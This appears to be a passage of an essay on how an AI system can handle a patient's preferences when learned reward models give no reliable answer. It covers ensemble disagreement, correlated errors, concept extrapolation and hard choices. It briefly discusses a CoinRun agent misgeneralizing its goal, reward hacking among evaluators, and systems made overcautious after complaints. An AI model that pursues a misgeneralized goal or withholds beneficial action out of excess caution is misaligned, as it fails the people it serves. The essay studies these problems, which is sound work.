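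Researchers could partly separate these diagnoses by giving one group the survival figures and another the deaths, and asking everyone to choose a treatment. They would then show everyone both versions, present arguments in different orders, and ask again. Suppose 18% of one group and 44% of the other chose radiation at first, and both shares ended near 30%. That would suggest that reflection leads both groups to similar choices. If the shares ended at 22% and 40%, many people's choices would still depend on which version they saw first. Even if everyone agreed, they could all be mistaken, perhaps because they had overestimated how bad radiation feels. Only reports from people who had gone through the treatment could reveal that overestimate.

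The woman's choice probably contains all three problems. Some of the ways the cold will affect her are still unknown, and she may need to think hard before she can say how she would weigh those effects against the nausea. If she is still undecided after learning the facts and thinking them through, the assistant could read every message she has ever written and not find her preference, because she has not formed one yet.

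## What a system can do when learned preferences give no reliable answer

An assistant that cannot determine the woman's preference can still act sensibly, but it first has to detect that it has no reliable answer. A reward model's scores alone don't show this, because the model scores every option, including options unlike anything in its training data. The scores can imply a 73% chance that she would want the warming treatment whether the training data included thousands of similar patients or none.

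### Noticing that a case is new

One common check is to train several reward models, on different parts of the data or from different random starting points, and compare their scores. The models have to give similar scores to answers that resemble many cases in the data in order to fit those cases, but their scores tend to spread out when an answer resembles few. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses the standard deviation of the scores to detect unfamiliar answers. Suppose five models score a familiar answer at 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and an unfamiliar one at −3, −1, 2, 3 and 4. The standard deviations are about 0.14 and 2.6, so the second answer deserves more suspicion.

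The spread in scores is only a rough guide. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) recommends treating it as a sign of missing knowledge rather than a complete measure of how abnormal a case is. The spread can also be wide on ordinary questions. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models scored a routine answer about who created Superman very differently. Some of that variation may be meaningless, because only the differences between a model's Bradley–Terry scores matter. A developer therefore has to put the models' scores on a common scale before comparing them.

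The more dangerous case is when the models agree but are all wrong. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) studied this problem in language models that imitate survey respondents, not in reward models. Six models estimated how people in 12 countries had answered 60 questions. An estimate counted as invalid if it was off by more than 10 percentage points, and Zerhoudi excluded cases where the samples were too small to tell. For differences between two countries, the models disagreed more about an invalid estimate than a valid one 87% of the time. For a single country's answers, the figure was 71%, where chance would give 50%.

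Disagreement between the models was an imperfect warning because it cannot reveal a mistake that every model makes, and all six models shared 58% of the variation in their errors. Much of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when Zerhoudi compared two countries. Zerhoudi also used real answers from seven countries to estimate the shared error on each question, then subtracted it from the estimates for the other five countries. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, although the models disagreed exactly as much as before. If the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement had been referred to people, the share of invalid estimates among the rest would have fallen only from 63.7% to 54.8%.

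Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone cannot expose a shared error of this kind. Suppose three reward models all give a gentle answer a score of 5. The answer may deserve 5, or it may deserve 2 while each model adds 3 points for gentleness. The scores are the same either way, so it takes outside evidence, such as patients' later reports, to tell which is true. Afrin and Shihab also use a formula for how many independent models a group is worth:

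effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

Here J is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In a small test, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even 100 models would be equivalent to only 1.8. The true number for the four models may be somewhat higher than 1.5, because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another model's scores, and noise in those scores looks like an error that all four share.

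Choosing models from different companies is not a dependable solution. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

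Every model the woman's assistant could consult has learned from people whose bodies stay at about 37 degrees. The models might all predict that she would want to be warm, and her temperature reading would then be a better warning than their scores that the prediction could be wrong. If no patient in the data has lived at 33 degrees, the assistant can report that any prediction about her goes beyond its evidence. But this check only covers measurements that somebody has taken, so it would miss a change in her set point if nobody had tested for one.

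### Keeping several readings of a preference

Once the assistant knows that the case is new, it can work out what her old preferences might mean there. Stuart Armstrong calls the underlying problem model splintering. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which Armstrong co-wrote, explains it using the definition of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unconsciousness and decay of the brain always followed. Surgeons then learned to stop a heart and restart it, so a police AI that still used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

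Model splintering happens when the world changes so much that a concept's usual features no longer go together. The response, concept extrapolation, is to extend the concept to the new circumstances while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. This definition gives no rule for choosing which part of the meaning to keep when some of it has to go. In defining death, people mostly settled on the brain rather than the heart. For the woman, being warm used to mean having a body at 37 degrees, feeling comfortable and having the energy to work, but with the implant these three may no longer go together.

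*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested a method for finding such alternatives in a video game where a character dodges monsters and lava to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the coin was then placed at random, an ordinary trained agent got it in 59.13% of levels, barely more than the 55.50% for a program that always moved right. In one level the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin behind it.

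The researchers' own agent first explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward. Their algorithm compared these levels with the training levels and produced two possible reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for going right. A cautious version of the agent, which maximised the average of the two, got the coin in 65.42% of levels. For another version, a person looked at two pictures, each showing success under one of the reward functions, and picked the picture with the coin. After further training on the matching reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

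This approach addresses part of the blind spot that reward models share. Models trained in the ordinary way may all learn the same simple explanation, while this method searches for explanations that fit the old cases but differ on the new ones. The evidence for it is limited. The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and the algorithm is proprietary and was tested by its developers on one game with two obvious candidate explanations.

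More varied training can also solve the coin problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere. Developers cannot vary the training data for body temperature in the same way, because they cannot collect data from patients who have lived at a range of body temperatures.

The person who chose between the pictures also knew that the coin was the point of the game, but the woman's friends don't know whether she cared about her temperature, her comfort or her energy, because she never had to choose between them until now. Averaging the possibilities may not help either, because the doctors must give her the treatment or withhold it, whereas in many levels the cautious agent could get the coin and then go right.

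### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the treatment is worth 10 to her if one reading of her preferences is correct and −30 if the other is, and the assistant gives these readings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Leaving her as she is counts as 0, and asking somebody subtracts 1 for the time and worry involved. Treating her without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 on average. An adviser who was always right would recommend the treatment with probability 0.6, so asking and following the answer would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 on average.

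If the adviser is right with probability q, whichever reading is correct, the sum becomes:

value of asking = 0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 30 − 1 = 18q − 13

An adviser who is right 60% of the time gives −2.2 on average, which is worse than leaving her alone. To break even, the adviser must be right 13/18 of the time, or about 72%. The relatives in the review of surrogates were right 68% of the time, which would give −0.76, even though they were predicting choices about much better understood conditions.

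The assistant could ignore a weak adviser instead of obeying, but then it would have no reason to ask. When the adviser who is right 60% of the time recommends the treatment, the chance that the treatment is correct rises from 60% to 69%. With these stakes, the treatment is worth giving only if that chance is above 75%. Asking helps only if the answer could change the decision, and here neither answer would, so the assistant would lose 1 by asking and gain nothing.

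Consulting more people helps only if they make different mistakes. Three advisers who were each right 68% of the time would be right 76% of the time by majority vote if their errors were independent. If their errors all came from the same false idea of permanent cold, they would still be right only 68% of the time. The woman's friends, like the reward models, learned about cold from bodies at 37 degrees, and their intuitions have never been shown to work in a case like hers. A nurse who checks whether she is shivering may give the assistant more information than all of them.

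Asking the woman herself is different, because her answer is not only evidence but also gives or withholds permission. She may be a poor judge of how she will feel in ten years, but she still has the right to refuse the treatment. The assistant uses the 72% threshold to judge when advice is useful, and the threshold does not affect that right.

### Holding back, and what it costs

When nobody can give a useful answer, a system can rely less on uncertain scores. Banerjee and colleagues train a language model to depart less from its usual behaviour where the reward models' scores vary more. In one version, the model favours answers with a high score relative to the variance. An answer that scores 4 with a variance of 4 has a ratio of 1, while an answer that scores 2 with a variance of 1 has a ratio of 2. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, it will now favour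 the second.

In a simple simulation with three options, a system that ignored the variance did worse than random choice 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for one that took it into account. The researchers then trained real language models many times with each method, and the results varied less with the cautious method. But they assumed that the scores scatter randomly around the correct value. If every reward model made the same error, the variance would stay low and the system would not become more cautious.

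Caution also depends on having a safe default. In the calculation about asking, leaving the woman alone was worth 0. If the cold is slowly exhausting her and doing nothing is worth −10, treating her at once is better, at −6. Asking an adviser who was always right would still be better than either, with an average of 1. But following the adviser who is right 60% of the time would now average −7, so the doctors would do better to treat her immediately.

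These figures are invented, but the problem is common. People often blame a system more readily for harm it causes than for harm it fails to prevent, so a developer who responds to complaints may make the system too cautious. If an assistant leaves a patient in the cold for an extra month, the patient might never learn that it had considered a treatment.

### Trying a little of the new life

A small trial can provide evidence that no one's opinion could provide. Before doctors permanently implant a spinal cord stimulator, a device that treats chronic pain with electrical pulses, they usually fit temporary wires for several days and remove them if the pain does not ease enough. The woman's doctors could likewise give her the warming treatment for two months once she is awake, stop it for two months, and ask her to compare. If the burden of such a trial is 1 and its result is right nine times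 in ten, its value under the formula for asking is 3.2.

Trying a device first does not always improve the final result. TRIAL-STIM, a British study of about 100 patients published in 2020, found no evidence that people who tested a stimulator first ended up in less pain than those who went straight to the permanent device. The test period may be too short, or early relief may be a poor predictor of later relief.

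A trial assumes less about the body than any other way to improve an answer, because the woman's own body supplies the feelings. But it assumes that the first two months resemble the years that follow. In Alice's example, the first two years after her crash were much worse than the later ones, so a two-month trial would have pointed to refusing life support. A trial can also change what a person wants, as when someone takes an addictive drug for a month and still craves it after doctors stop supplying it.

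Previews are safer but reveal less. Before her operation, the woman could have spent an afternoon in a cold room, where her body would have worked to stay at 37 degrees. She would have learned how cold skin feels, but not what it is like to have a heart and brain at 33 degrees. Taking the drug for a day would have given her a more accurate preview of the nausea, though not of what it is like to expect another such day every week.

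Some changes do not allow a reversible trial. A company could run a copy of her mind for a week, but ending the trial would mean switching the copy off, and people would want the trial to help them decide, among other things, whether that is permissible.

### Helping her reach a conclusion

Even after feeling the cold and nausea in a trial, she may not know how much weight to give each. Hospitals already use decision aids for such choices. These leaflets, videos or programs set out the options, show the risks and ask patients to consider what matters to them. In 2024, Dawn Stacey and colleagues reviewed 209 trials and found that patients who used decision aids knew more, judged risks more accurately and were more likely to choose in line with their stated values.

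An AI assistant could give her the same kind of help with a choice that no leaflet covers. It could describe the nausea both as one bad day a week and as 52 a year, remind her of past decisions that favor each option, and use dilemmas like those in the Singapore system to draw out her priorities. It could also steer her, perhaps unintentionally, by the order in which it presented the arguments, so developers would need to test whether changing that order changed patients' conclusions.

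People always deliberate in some bodily state, so deliberation may not get them beyond passing feelings. The office workers who chose next week's snack after lunch gave too little weight to the hunger they would feel when it arrived. Someone in a warm room who thinks about permanent cold may make the same kind of mistake. The assistant could reduce this risk by raising the question several times, including on a day when she is cold and on one when she feels sick. If she gives the same answer each time, it probably does not depend on how she felt. If her answer changes when she feels sick, the assistant can show her the pattern, but she will have to decide which answer to trust.

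### Predicting where reflection would lead

People deliberate slowly, and they get tired or die before they have considered everything. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these predicted wishes agreed.

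Yudkowsky illustrated the basic idea with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes and wants the one that contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help him will give him box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. A doctor reasons the same way when she tells a patient that the drug he has requested will not treat his illness.

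Fred would agree as soon as he opened the boxes. It is much less certain that a person would agree with a prediction of what she would want after thinking for centuries and changing her character. People who start with different values, or hear the same arguments in a different order, may never reach the same conclusions. An AI that acts only where people's wishes agree would limit the damage from this, but may have very little to act on. A monk and a soldier may also both wish to be better people and mean opposite things by it, so the designers would have to decide whose wishes to include and which changes count as improving a person rather than replacing her.

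Another objection is that a person need not defer to her improved self, just as Alice might not want to become someone content with paralysis. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 against theories that define a person's good by what she would want if fully informed. He doubted that anyone could appreciate every life open to her from a single point of view, because some lives feel as they do only to people who have not experienced the others.

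Extrapolation raises a further problem for preferences that depend on the body. An AI that simulated only the woman's reasoning would leave out the shivering and sickness that give her a reason to care about the choice. The simulation might conclude that temperature is unimportant, which would be true for the simulation but not for her. Similarly, a woman who fasts for her religion gives up food she badly wants. A simulation of her that never got hungry could approve of the fast without giving anything up.

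The AI could simulate her body as well, but it would have to choose between her old body and her new one. Simulating the old one would reproduce the preferences of someone with a body temperature of 37 degrees, while simulating the new one would require facts about life with the implant that nobody has. Also, if the simulated mind ran a thousand times faster than usual while the body kept its normal pace, one day of nausea would seem to last nearly three years. And if the simulation were detailed enough to feel sick, the AI would be making someone ill in order to predict the woman's preferences.

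These objections apply less to modest uses of the idea. Correcting a false belief about the drug's side effects changes very little about the woman, and she can confirm afterwards that she agrees. The harder the prediction is for her to check, the more it depends on the designers' judgment about how people ought to develop.

### Choices that have no ranking to discover

Yudkowsky's proposal assumes that reflection would often reveal what people want. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that some choices have no ranking to reveal. In *Human in the Loop!*, she defines a hard choice as one between options that are on a par, meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically each option is better in some respects, as with living in the city or the country.

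*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a standard test that separates such cases from ties. Suppose the woman has no preference between staying cold and taking the treatment. If the two were equally good, each would have the same score, say 5. A better drug that shortened the nausea from 24 hours to 23 might raise the treatment's score to 5.1, and she should then prefer the treatment to staying cold. If she prefers the better drug to the old one but still has no preference between it and staying cold, no set of scores can represent her preferences. A Bradley–Terry model would assign scores anyway, and with scores of 5.1 and 5 it would put her chance of choosing the better drug over staying cold at about 52%.

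Wang argues that AI agents designed to optimise cannot recognise hard choices. An agent that combines several aims into one weighted score will always find a winner or a tie. An agent can instead list every option that no other option beats on all counts, but this list includes too much. Preventing a genocide does not beat a slice of cake on taste, so both would stay on the list, although the choice between them is easy. Wang adds that human oversight is not enough in many settings, and explores using a group of models instead. The models might give different answers about the woman's choice because it is hard or because they lack data, and the two causes call for different responses.

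Chang wants designers to build systems that recognise hard choices and bring people in to make them. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a research project she is leading on this. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, she says that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts people's values. She also rejects tossing a coin between such options, though she thinks it is acceptable when we are uncertain or cannot compare the options at all.

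Chang proposes instead that people can commit to an option. The *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, summarises her example of choosing whether to spend one's life with Tom, Dick or Harry. A person who commits to Harry puts herself behind something about him, and this makes him the best partner for her, although he was not the best before. If she drifts into a relationship with him without committing, he remains on a par with the others. What people do in hard choices therefore helps determine what they have reason to value later.

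If Chang is right, even a perfect prediction could not replace the woman's decision. The assistant might correctly predict that she would commit to her work and accept the nausea for its sake, but the commitment would not make the treatment better for her until she made it. This also counts against extrapolating her wishes, since a commitment made by a simulation of her would not be her own.

Some philosophers would reply that hard choices are hard only because we don't know enough. Wang rejects this view but describes it as a minority position with serious defenders. A trial would provide some evidence. If the woman had lived both with and without the treatment for a year, understood both lives well and was still torn after a small improvement to one of them, ignorance would be a less convincing explanation of why she found the choice hard.

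The body also limits what a commitment can do. By committing to her work, the woman may change how much a day of nausea matters to her, but she will still be sick. If the nausea spread to five days a week, the treatment would probably no longer be on a par with staying cold, and no commitment would make it a good choice. On a day when the drug had made her sick, she might also commit to staying cold and regret it the next morning.

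While she is unconscious, she cannot commit to anything, and on Chang's account, friends who chose for her would be making their own commitment. Her doctors therefore have a reason to prefer the option she could most easily reverse when she wakes, as long as it does not harm her too much in the meantime. They could start the treatment and let her stop it, or keep her comfortable and wait.
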